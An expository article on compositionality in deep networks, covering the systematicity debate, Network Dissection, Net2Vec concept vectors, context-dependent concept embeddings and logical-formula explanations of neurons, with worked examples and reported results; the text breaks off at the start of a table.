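# Compositionality in deep networks: attributing concepts to units and testing whether they combine

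## What compositionality means and the ways it is tested

A representation is compositional if its parts keep their meaning in new combinations. English phrases are mostly compositional, so someone who knows the words "green" and "piano" understands "green piano" on first hearing it. Deep networks are the layered systems of artificial neurons behind current image classifiers and language models. They learn their representations from data, and ordinary training does not require those representations to have parts. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether the representations have parts anyway.

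Suppose a small image classifier is trained on pictures of red circles, blue circles and red squares, then tested on a picture of a blue square. The blue square is a held-out combination, meaning that it is absent from training although each of its parts appears there. If the network has one internal signal for colour and another for shape, and its output depends on both, it should classify the blue square correctly. If it has instead learned one template per combination, it has no template for this picture and will probably output the most similar combination from training. Correct behaviour on held-out combinations is called compositional generalisation.

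### Units, concepts and embeddings

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of many units. A unit is a component with a measurable activation, a number that varies with the input. It may be a single neuron or, in many image networks, a convolutional filter, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position and so produces a map of activations. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector called the input's embedding at that layer, so a layer of 512 neurons gives an embedding of 512 numbers.

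A concept is a property that people can label in the input, such as "dog", "blue" or "plural subject". To match units with concepts, researchers run the trained network on a probe dataset, a set of labelled inputs that serves to study the network and plays no part in training it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, worked out a procedure for images. For each filter they choose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They stretch the coarse activation map to the size of the image, mark every pixel above the threshold, and compare the marked region with the region that people labelled. The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

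$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Here M is the set of pixels where the unit is active and L is the set of pixels that carry the label. Suppose an image has six pixels, the label "blue" covers pixels 1, 2 and 3, and the unit is active at pixels 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two sets share two pixels and together cover five, so the IoU is 2/5, or 0.4. Pixel 6 is in neither set, so it does not count. Excluding such pixels matters because most concepts fill only a small part of most pictures, and a measure that counted agreement on empty background would give a high score to a unit that never responds. For a whole dataset, Bau and colleagues divide the sum of the intersections over all images by the sum of the unions.

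IoU penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to pets and six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" scores 1, "dog" scores 2/3 and "animal" scores 1/2. In practice researchers accept much lower values. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept once its IoU exceeds 0.04, which two regions of equal size reach when about 8% of each overlaps the other. A unit called a "dog detector" may therefore fit the label quite loosely. The names also depend on the dataset, because a unit that responds to a concept nobody labelled will score badly on every available label.

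Some units respond to several unrelated concepts, say cats and car bonnets. Researchers call these polysemantic, and no single label describes them. The opposite happens as well, when a concept is spread thinly over many units. For that reason researchers often look for a concept in a whole layer at once with a linear readout, a classifier that decides from a weighted sum of activations:

$$s = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b$$

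A linear readout for "blue" computes s = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b, where a₁ to aₙ are the units' activations and b is a constant. It answers "blue" when s is above zero. The weights w₁ to wₙ make up the concept vector for "blue". A linear readout trained to study a network is also called a linear probe.

### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, which they knew as connectionist models, could not explain how people think. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl", they observed, also understands "the girl loves John". A system has systematicity if it can handle one combination of parts and can also handle the others built from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted native speakers with a person who has memorised an enormous phrase book. Any entry in a phrase book can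 be learned without the next, so this person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, a kind of gap that native speakers do not have.

Grammar explains why someone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Suppose that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, that "John" and "Mary" are noun phrases, and that "saw" is a transitive verb. These rules produce four sentences, including "John saw John" and "Mary saw Mary". If each sentence were an unanalysed whole, understanding one would imply nothing about understanding the others, just as knowing the word "rabbit" implies nothing about knowing the word "tree". Thought seems to be systematic in the same way, since anyone who can think that John saw Mary can also think that Mary saw John. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded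 that thoughts have constituents too, and added that a constituent must contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. The idiom "kick the bucket" breaks this condition, so knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean doesn't help someone understand it.

They argued that networks do not come with such constituents. A network can contain a node for "John saw Mary" and lack one for "Mary saw John", because the label on one node has no consequences for the labels on the rest. Breaking the sentence into features such as "John-as-seer" and "Mary-as-seen" does not solve the problem, because "John-as-seer" and "John-as-seen" are still separate atoms, and a network could have either without the other. The representations form an arbitrary list rather than a set generated by a grammar, so any of them could be missing. On this account, minds with arbitrary gaps should be common.

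Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the reply that an engineer could decide to build only networks that have both nodes. They granted this, but answered that the decision explains nothing until someone identifies the mechanism that makes the two nodes occur together. They therefore demanded an explanation of systematic behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) also take the argument to be that associative learning may produce a systematic network but does not guarantee one. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could serve as an account of how a brain might implement a symbolic system, which presupposes that networks can behave systematically.

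In an early reply, *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that the case assumes connectionists do without structured representations, when many were trying to build them into networks. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) lists other replies from the same years, including Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which embed symbolic structures in vectors without loss. These constructions show that a network can have constituents, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces any.

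Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a symbolic system can have gaps too. For example, a rule could allow "John" as the first term of a relation but never as the second. Such a rule is more complicated than the ordinary one and would need its own justification, so symbols make systematicity the default but do not guarantee it. Goodale and Mascarenhas still think the challenge is unmet, and wrote their paper to dispute a 2023 claim by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni to have met it with a special training method.

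Researchers also disagree about how constant a part has to be. Smolensky held that a network's representation of "coffee" would differ between a can with coffee, a tree with coffee and a man with coffee, and that only a family resemblance connects the versions. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the inference that if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" stood for a slightly different relation in each premise, it would be hard to see why the conclusion follows. This reply is convincing for logical relations but less so for concepts such as coffee. Anyone looking for parts inside a network has to decide how much a part may vary between contexts and still count as the same part.

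### Three claims that come apart

The statement that a network is compositional can mean at least three things:

- (a) A unit's responses fit a description that combines concepts, such as "blue and square".
- (b) The network has separable parts, for instance one for colour and one for shape, and combines them to produce its output.
- (c) The network behaves correctly on held-out combinations, such as the blue square.

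A description can fit a unit without showing that the network has separable parts. A unit that responds only to blue squares fits "blue and square" perfectly, but it may be a template of the kind that a network without separable parts would use. Separable parts also don't have to appear in single units, as Bau and colleagues argue in a short algebraic argument. If a layer's activations are rotated, so that each unit carries a mixture of what several units carried before, and the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network still gives the same output for every input. A linear readout can also extract the same information from the rotated layer, but the labels that fitted its single units may no longer fit.

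A system can interpret sentences correctly without representing their parts. This is easiest to see in a language of four sentences, which Goodale and Mascarenhas write as aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. With a for John, b for Mary and R for "saw", these are the four sentences from the grammar above. A lookup table that stores the meaning of each whole sentence handles all four without error, and is probably the most efficient solution for so small a language. But nothing in the table stands for John, and nothing about it explains why it has four entries rather than three.

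However, a table filled only from training data would have no entry for a sentence left out of training, so it would fail a true held-out test. It could pass only if the missing entry got in some other way. This is a practical worry with large language models, because developers train them on so much web text that it is increasingly hard to keep test material out of the training data, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

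A model can also have separate parts for separate concepts and still give wrong answers. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) describes a probabilistic model with separate variables for colour and shape, which makes it compositional by construction. It can still classify a blue circle as a red circle if its prior for blue, the probability it assigns to blue before any evidence from the picture, is low enough. Suppose the prior is 1% for blue and 99% for red, and the pixels are ten times as likely to come from a blue object as from a red one. The odds of blue against red are then 10 × 1/99, or about 0.1, so the model assigns red a probability of about 91%. It gets the shape right, but it would make the same colour mistake with a blue square. A researcher who looked only at its answers might conclude that it had never separated colour from shape.

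McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, suggest another way this could happen. The older model word2vec is a table that assigns each word a learned vector, and the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Later work has questioned how well such sums hold, but McCoy and colleagues assume them for the sake of argument. The regularity comes from training on all four words. If "queen" were missing from the training text, its vector would not have been moved into place, even if the other three were. Similarly, a network might develop compositional representations only for the combinations in its training data.

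### Which evidence bears on which claim

The evidence for a unit's description is a match between the unit's activations and labels on a probe dataset, scored for example by IoU. This match is a correlation between inputs and the unit's response, and it doesn't measure how the unit affects the rest of the network.

It is harder to show that a network has separable parts. If a linear readout detects "blue" in a layer, information about blue is available there, but Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the network uses it. They distinguish descriptive methods like this from interventions, which change something inside the network and record the effect. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that a researcher has to choose beforehand which property to look for, so a probe will not find a part that nobody thought of.

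The usual intervention is ablation, which means removing or disabling part of a network to see what stops working. Lepori and colleagues ablate subnetworks, which are subsets of a trained network's weights that can be run or removed separately. If the network handles colour and shape separately, it should contain a subnetwork that can tell colours apart but is poor at shapes, and removing it should damage performance on colour far more than on shape. If the network has learned only specific combinations of colour and shape, the removal should damage both about equally.

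What counts as a part also depends on the input. For a blue square, the embedding may only need to be the sum of a vector for blue and a vector for square. McCoy and colleagues explain that a sum is not enough for sentences, because addition ignores order and "John saw Mary" would get the same embedding as "Mary saw John". The network also needs to represent who saw whom, and evidence that it has a part for each word does not show whether it does.

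Tests on held-out combinations measure a network's behaviour, and what they show depends mostly on how the data is split between training and test. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a minimal example with inputs of three binary digits. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs and leaves out 100 and 110. Every digit takes both values in training, but a 1 in first place never occurs with a 0 in last place. If the training data included red circles, new photographs of red circles would be a different and easier test, because they contain no new combination.

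Success on such a test does not settle whether the network has parts, because two networks with identical behaviour can carry out quite different computations. Failure does not settle it either, as the model with the low prior for blue shows. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that behaviour matters most directly to anyone who wants to use the network, but they insist that systematicity in the 1988 sense is more than behaviour. Willkomm and colleagues rank accuracy on a standard benchmark as the weakest evidence, below tests that deliberately vary the structure of the input beyond the regularities of training. Both can reveal that a network fails to apply a rule systematically. To establish that it does apply one, they require a researcher to recover an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and show that this grammar predicts the network's outputs.

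## Net2Vec: describing a concept as a weighted combination of filters

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) labels each filter with at most one concept, the one with the highest IoU. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) instead starts with a concept and learns a weight for every filter in a layer. It then measures how many filters are needed to represent each concept and how many concepts share a filter. If most concepts are spread over many filters, a search for the separable parts of a network has to include combinations of filters as well as single ones.

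### Network Dissection and BRODEN

Bau and colleagues built their probe dataset, BRODEN (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), by merging five existing collections of labelled images. It has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, divided into scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

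To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most activated each filter of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5). They compared names only for filters that people could interpret, which were 194 of the 256 at conv5. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic names at conv5, compared with 91% of names that other people wrote. At conv1 the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because BRODEN has few words for simple visual patterns.

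Bau and colleagues also tested whether single filters are more meaningful than random combinations of them. Earlier work had found that the two looked equally meaningful. They rotated the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, which replaced its 256 filters with 256 random mixtures and preserved all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned some concepts with single filters, since otherwise the mixtures would have detected as many concepts.

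That result does not mean that a concept is confined to one filter, and Bau and colleagues accept that concepts often align with several. Fong and Vedaldi add that AlexNet's conv5 has 256 filters while BRODEN alone lists more than a thousand concepts, so if each filter stood for exactly one concept, most concepts would have no filter.

BRODEN is still in use. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses its concept list as one of two vocabularies for naming neurons, and *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses its categories to name learned combinations of filters. BRODEN's labels need checking, at least in some versions. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports wrong labels for certain concepts that its image encoder had seemed unable to recognise. It used a repackaged version of BRODEN made of image crops, so the errors may not be in the original pixel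 labels.

### How Net2Vec learns a concept vector

Fong and Vedaldi took an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object, and left its weights unchanged. They ran the BRODEN images through it and recorded the activation map A_k(x) of each filter k on each image x. They set each filter's threshold T_k as in Network Dissection, at the top 0.5% of its activations, and counted a position above it as 1 and any other as 0. They then learned a weight w_k for each filter and combined the maps:

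$$M(x;w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol 𝟙 is the 0-or-1 map, which Net2Vec enlarges to the size of the labelled image. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as part of the concept if the result is above 1/2, which happens when the weighted sum is above zero. The list of weights is called the concept vector and has 256 entries at conv5.

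Suppose a picture has eight pixels, and a dog covers pixels 1 to 4. Filter 1 responds to dogs' heads and is active at pixels 1 and 2. Filter 2 responds to anything furry and is active at pixels 3 and 4, but also at 5 and 6, which show a shaggy rug. Filter 3 responds to rugs and is active at pixels 5, 6 and 7. The best single filter for "dog" is filter 1, with an IoU of 2/4, or 0.5. Filter 2 scores 2/6 and filter 3 scores 0. Now let the weights be 2, 1 and −2:

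| Pixels | Content | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Weighted sum | Sigmoid | Marked as dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | dog's head | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| 3, 4 | dog's body | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | yes |
| 5, 6 | shaggy rug | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | no |
| 7 | smooth rug | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | no |
| 8 | wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | no |

The combination marks exactly the dog, so its IoU is 1. Filter 3 does not overlap with dogs, so Network Dissection would never connect it with them. But without filter 3, the combination would also mark the shaggy rug as dog.

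With two positive weights, the formula marks every pixel where either filter is active, and a negative weight can cancel a positive one. But because the formula has no constant term, no pair of weights marks only the pixels where both filters are active. If the two weights add up to more than zero, at least one is positive, and that filter also marks pixels where it is active alone. The formula therefore cannot combine a "furry" filter and a "dog-shaped" filter into "furry and dog-shaped" without a contribution from another filter. Later work describes single neurons with logical formulas, which can contain "and" directly.

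Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights for each concept by gradient descent on this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\Big[\alpha\, M(x;w)\,L(x) + (1-\alpha)\,(1-M(x;w))\,(1-L(x))\Big]$$

N is the number of images, L(x) is 1 on pixels that carry the label and 0 elsewhere, and the expression in brackets is summed over pixels. The weight α is 1 minus the average share of the picture that the concept fills. If dogs fill 10% of the average dog picture, α is 0.9 and a dog pixel counts nine times as much as a background pixel, so the dog and the background have equal total weight. Without this weighting, a combination could do well by marking nothing, since it would be right on 90% of pixels.

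Fong and Vedaldi describe the loss as binary cross-entropy, the standard choice for yes-or-no predictions, but their printed formula omits the logarithms used in binary cross-entropy. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) reuse the loss in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* and point out that it makes the problem non-convex, so training can settle on suboptimal weights. A low score may therefore come from the fitting procedure rather than the network.

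To compare combinations with single filters, Fong and Vedaldi picked each concept's best filter on training images and scored both methods on separate validation images. They used only images that contain the concept, so a combination for "dog" is not penalized for also responding to cars in pictures without dogs.

A second task, classification, covers this gap. The readout has to decide whether the concept appears anywhere in an image:

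$$f(x;w,b) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k \bar{A}_k(x)\Big)$$

Here Ā_k(x) is the filter's average activation over the whole image, with no threshold, and b is a constant. Fong and Vedaldi balanced the images with and without the concept, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Classification needs only image-level labels and covers 1,189 concepts. Segmentation, the pixel-by-pixel task, covers the 682 concepts with pixel labels.

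### What combinations add to single filters

Fong and Vedaldi report the share of concepts for which the learned combination does at least as well as the best single filter:

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a single filter is a combination with all other weights at zero. With perfect fitting and unlimited data, the combination would never score lower. The size of the gains is better evidence that concepts are spread across filters. Even for colours, which seem simple enough for one filter, combinations scored up to four times as high. In *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, Fong and Vedaldi report gains of up to 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy for individual concepts.

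Most of the segmentation failures were either concepts with only 10 to 100 training images, where the weights overfit, or objects that fill less than 1% of the picture. The activation maps at conv5 have 13 × 13 positions, so an object that small covers fewer than two of them. This probably explains why the segmentation figure falls with depth even though the network's representations of objects generally improve. In classification, 103 of the 133 concepts that failed at conv5 had at most 20 positive training images.

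Fong and Vedaldi tested how many filters a concept needs by refitting with only the filters that had the largest weights, varying how many they kept. At conv5, segmentation was best with 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, most categories levelled off by about 50 filters, and scenes came close to their best with about 15.

These numbers are only a rough guide to how widely the network spreads a concept. Extra filters cannot remove information, so the drop in performance on materials and parts beyond 8 filters must come from the fitting. Fong and Vedaldi also explain it this way, saying that learning becomes less stable when there are more weights to fit. Grouping concepts by category also obscures differences between them. Segmentation of "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as filters were added, while "bird" and "cow" peaked early and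 "tv monitor" fell sharply after its peak.

Scores summed over a whole dataset can also make a single filter look more reliable than it is. For "dog" and "train", the best filter had an IoU of zero on many individual pictures, often because no activation passed the threshold. The pictures that activate a filter most strongly can also mislead. The best conv5 filter for "train" responded more strongly to 26 pictures without a train than to any picture with one. Fong and Vedaldi therefore recommend showing examples from the whole range of scores. The learned combinations gave recognisable outlines of dogs and aeroplanes even for most of the low-scoring pictures.

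Single filters are still informative about the combinations. With negative weights set to zero, a filter's IoU correlated significantly with its weight for about 82% of concepts at conv5 and 47% at conv1. This correlation leaves out the contribution of filters with negative weights, like the rug detector in the example, which help by ruling things out.

Many filters are the best match for several concepts. At conv1, about 15% of filters were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in segmentation. Some of this overlap is inevitable because 682 concepts share 64 filters there, an average of 10.7 concepts per filter. Many of the matches are very poor. One conv1 filter was the best for "red" with an IoU of 0.10, but also for "truck" with 0.004 and "forklift" with 0.0000. It was the best match for "forklift" only because no other filter did better, and it does not usefully encode forklifts.

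The evidence at conv5 is stronger. Fong and Vedaldi list 13 filters with an IoU above 0.15 for two or more concepts on both training and validation images. One matched "sheep", "horse" and "cow" at about 0.2 each, and its top images suggest that it detects the torsos of grazing animals. Another matched "bicycle", "steering wheel", "labyrinth" and "paisley", which share circular or swirling shapes. Filters like these may look polysemantic only because BRODEN has no label for the one coherent property each responds to.

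The pattern holds for other networks too. Fong and Vedaldi tested two other image classifiers, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and five self-supervised AlexNets, which learn without human labels, for example by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Combining filters improved the self-supervised networks' scores by a factor of 5 to 6 and the supervised networks' scores by a factor of 2 to 4. Fong and Vedaldi take this to mean that self-supervised networks spread BRODEN's concepts over more filters. This is consistent with Bau and colleagues' earlier finding that such networks have few single-filter object detectors. But the improvement ratio can also be large because the single-filter score is small, so it does not show that self-supervised networks represent the concepts better.

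### Adding and subtracting concept vectors

Each concept vector has one weight per filter, so two concepts can be compared by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At conv5, the segmentation vector nearest to "dog" was "cat" (0.81), followed by "horse" and "muzzle" (both 0.73). In classification, the nearest were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). The results differ because segmentation works pixel by pixel, where cats resemble dogs, while classification only requires evidence that a dog is somewhere in the picture, such as a muzzle.

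Vectors over different networks' filters cannot be compared directly, so Fong and Vedaldi computed the cosines between all pairs of concepts within each network and compared the resulting tables. By this measure, the classification vectors agreed better with WordNet (a database of relations between word meanings) and word2vec than the segmentation vectors did. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes Net2Vec as a tool for analyzing whole feature spaces, unsuited to analyzing single components.

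Fong and Vedaldi also tried the arithmetic that word2vec had made famous. If a concept vector were a sum of parts, "grass" minus "green" plus "blue" might give something blue that fills large areas of a picture. These are their results with segmentation vectors at conv5:

| Sum | Nearest concepts, with cosine |
|---|---|
| grass + blue − green | sky (0.17), patio (0.10), greenhouse (0.10), purple (0.09), water (0.09) |
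| grass − green | earth (0.22), path (0.21), brown (0.18), sand (0.16), patio (0.15) |
| tree − wood | plant (0.36), flower (0.29), brush (0.29), bush (0.28), green (0.25) |
| person − torso | foot (0.12), hand (0.10), grass (0.09), mountain pass (0.09), backpack (0.09) |

The sum's cosine of 0.17 with "sky" corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so the two vectors are nearly at right angles. Among 682 random directions in 256 dimensions, the one nearest to a given vector would have a cosine of about 0.19 on average. Real concept vectors are not random, so this comparison is rough, but a cosine of 0.17 is not in itself evidence of closeness. The list presumably also leaves out the inputs, as lists for such analogies usually do. If "grass", "blue" and "green" were at right angles to one another, the sum would have a cosine of 0.58 with both "grass" and "blue", far above its cosine with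 "sky".

The remaining evidence is the ranking, in which "sky" came first out of hundreds of candidates, well ahead of "patio". The lists for "grass − green" and "tree − wood" also make sense. These results support the modest claim that detectors for related concepts share some structure, but they do not show that "sky" is built from the same parts as "grass" with the colour exchanged. Four examples without a control are also too few to establish a general rule, and later readers have sometimes overstated them. Mikriukov and colleagues, for example, credit Net2Vec with the approximation that a tree is wood plus green, although "green" comes only fifth in the list for "tree − wood".

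Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested whether a language model's vector for a mathematical concept is a weighted sum of its vectors for the concept's parts. Mathematics suits this test because its definitions specify the parts. A monoid, for instance, is a semigroup with an identity element. Each concept vector is the average activation on texts about the concept minus the average over all concepts, rather than a set of readout weights. For 14 structures, the best weighted sum of the vectors for the parts explained about 20% of the variation in the vector for the whole, only slightly more than the 12 to 17% explained by sums of vectors for random concepts.

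Gangloff then looked at 21 pairs of structures whose definitions differ by one requirement, such as having inverses. If a requirement had its own vector, the difference between the two structures' vectors should point the same way in every pair that adds that requirement. The mean cosine between these differences was only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.005 to 0.014 for pairs that add different requirements. Simple word statistics from the same texts gave 0.17, so what little structure the concept vectors have may come from vocabulary.

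The models may still encode the mathematical structure when the arithmetic fails. Gangloff trained a linear probe to separate true statements of the form "x is a c" from near misses, such as "the symmetric group S₃ is an abelian group" (it is a group, but not an abelian one). On structures left out of its training, the probe ranked a true statement above a near miss about 85% of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters and 98% in one with 32 billion. The models contained the information, but vectors averaged over whole texts did not capture it. Arithmetic can therefore fail because of the vectors, and successful arithmetic would need the same scrutiny.

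Another reason for caution with Net2Vec's sums is that a readout's weights describe how to detect a concept, which is different from what the concept adds to the activations. Gangloff drew a similar distinction between the vector that reads a concept and the one that makes the model write its name, and found the two nearly at right angles for mathematical concepts. So even if "grass + blue − green" gave a perfect sky detector, the embedding of a picture of the sky might not be the sum of a blue part and another part. Later studies of image models test directly whether embeddings add up in this way.

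### Why a distributed code need not be compositional

Net2Vec gives good evidence that each concept is spread over many filters, but this does not settle whether the representation is compositional. Suppose a network gives each of four pictures (a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square) its own random pattern of activation over 256 filters. No filter stands for blue, and the patterns for the two blue pictures have nothing in common. A linear readout trained on all four pictures can still separate blue from red without error, because almost any four patterns in a 256-dimensional space can be linearly split into any two groups. Net2Vec would therefore find a concept vector for "blue" that uses many filters.

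If the blue square is held out when the readout is trained, the readout can only guess at it. It has learned the pattern of the blue circle from the other three pictures, but the blue square's pattern is unrelated. In a compositional code it would succeed, because blue would contribute the same thing to both patterns. A network can also be compositional but hardly distributed, for example if it has one filter for blue and one for square.

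Fong and Vedaldi's validation images can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they come from the same collection as the training images and a concept appears alongside mostly the same other concepts in both. A better test would change what the concept appears with and check whether its vector still works. Two later projects that build on Net2Vec come closer to doing this.

### Concept vectors in different contexts

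Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the single vector per concept with one per image, which they call a local concept embedding (LoCE). For an image x in which people have outlined the concept with a mask c, they look for the weights v that best reproduce the outline in that image alone:

$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\sigma\Big(\sum_k v_k A_k(x)\Big),\ c\Big)$$

The LoCE loss has the same form as in Net2Vec, but the activation maps keep their full range of values instead of becoming 0 or 1. Net2Vec learns weights that separate cats from backgrounds in general, whereas each LoCE vector separates one particular cat from its own background, such as a sofa. Comparing the vectors for many cats shows how much the weights for that concept vary.

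Concept vectors vary considerably. Mikriukov and colleagues computed them for six networks and grouped similar ones together. In networks that locate objects in street scenes and other photographs, "car" split into near, middle-distance and distant cars. Networks that only classify whole images had the first two groups but no distant cars, perhaps because they had trained on close-up pictures. Concepts such as "car", "bus" and "truck" also overlapped, and more than 20% of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to a different concept. The vectors also reflected context. For example, a search with the vector for a cat beside a computer screen retrieved other cats beside screens.

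The LoCE vectors for one concept show much the same family resemblance that Smolensky expected among a network's versions of "coffee", but the method exaggerates how much they vary. Even if the network represents a cat identically in two images, the weights that separate it from a sofa can differ from those that separate it from a lawn, because the backgrounds differ. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the background and consider it useful for finding unusual images.

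Averaging the vectors better shows what they have in common. When Mikriukov and colleagues averaged within groups, such as distant cars, the resulting vectors segmented new images about as well as Net2Vec or slightly better. An average over the whole concept did worse than Net2Vec and about as well as a version restricted to 16 filters. The best single filter did worst. Representing a concept with one vector therefore loses some information, but the vector can still segment the concept.

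In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) changed the context directly by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They then measured how well existing concept vectors still found the objects. They tested Net2Vec vectors and averaged LoCE vectors, both fitted with a more stable loss, on more than 50 concepts in seven networks. On changed and unchanged images together, Net2Vec's average IoU rose with depth, from 0.23 in early layers to 0.38 in middle layers and 0.45 in late ones. The averaged LoCE vectors did slightly better at every depth (0.27, 0.40 and 0.48), unlike in the earlier comparison.

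Compared with arbitrary backgrounds, machinery lowered Net2Vec's IoU by 38% for boats and 33% for trains, while open land raised it by 21% for boats. Machinery lowered the scores of nearly all concepts, so much of the loss probably comes from visual clutter rather than a learned link between, say, boats and water. Boats also scored higher on dry land than at the water, which is hard to explain if the network had learned such a link.

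Schwalbe and colleagues warn in particular about wild animals on roads, which matters for self-driving cars. Their Net2Vec results show only small effects there: a loss of 2.2% for elephants and 0.9% for foxes, and a gain of 0.7% for wild boars. Street signs lost more, 9.7%, although they normally appear on roads. Pasting pictures onto backgrounds also introduces errors. "Potted plant" lost 16.5% in front of gardens, where the background may contain plants that the outline leaves out.

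The researchers then refitted the vectors on objects with random backgrounds. The new vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the old ones. They did better on changed backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. One new background per training image was enough to get this result. The improvement was large for concepts such as "cow", "dog" and "dining table", which suggests that the original vectors had picked up the background from the example images. The networks contained a signal for these concepts that transferred better to new backgrounds than the one the original vectors used.

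## Explaining single neurons with logical formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) look for a logical combination of concepts that describes when a single neuron is active, such as "water or river, but not blue". Net2Vec works in the other direction, starting with a concept and finding the filters that together detect it. A combination of concepts can fit a neuron better than the single label Network Dissection assigns, and it can help to tell whether a neuron that responds to several concepts is polysemantic or responds to something they have in common.

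### How the search works

Here, a "neuron" in an image network means a convolutional filter. As in Network Dissection, Mu and Andreas mark the pixels where the filter's activation is in its top 0.5%. They compare this mask with the masks of logical formulas, which come entirely from human labels. "A AND B" marks the pixels that carry both labels, "A OR B" marks those that carry at least one, and "A AND NOT B" marks those that carry A but not B. The formula with the highest IoU becomes the explanation.

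There are too many formulas to try them all. With 1,200 concepts and three connectives, there are about 15 billion ways to build a formula of three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which keeps only a short list of candidates at each step:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using each connective in turn. Score the results and again keep the ten best.
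3. Repeat step 2 up to a maximum length, then return the best formula found.

A formula can correct a neuron's single-concept label. For one neuron, the best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts scores 0.12, and one of ten scores 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields and several kinds of court, and excludes football fields and railings. The neuron seems to detect sports grounds in general.

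### Neurons in a scene classifier

Mu and Andreas first studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify images by type of scene. They used the scene images in BRODEN, which are labelled with 1,105 concepts. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. For two masks of equal size, an IoU of 0.059 means that 11% of each mask overlaps the other, and 0.099 means that 18% does, so even the long formulas miss most of what the neurons respond to.

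As with Net2Vec's combinations, some of the rise was inevitable because a single concept is also a formula. The search also has far more chances to match a neuron's pixels by luck, and it chooses and scores each formula on the same images.

Longer formulas also distinguish between neurons that share a label. When labels were limited to one concept, 15 neurons shared the label "pool table", and only 42% of labels belonged to a single neuron. With three concepts, 97% of formulas belonged to a single neuron. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that neurons are specialised. But with billions of formulas available, even two quite similar neurons would rarely get the same one.

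To find out whether the combinations made sense, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic:

| What the neuron responds to | Neurons | Example of the type |
|---|---|---|
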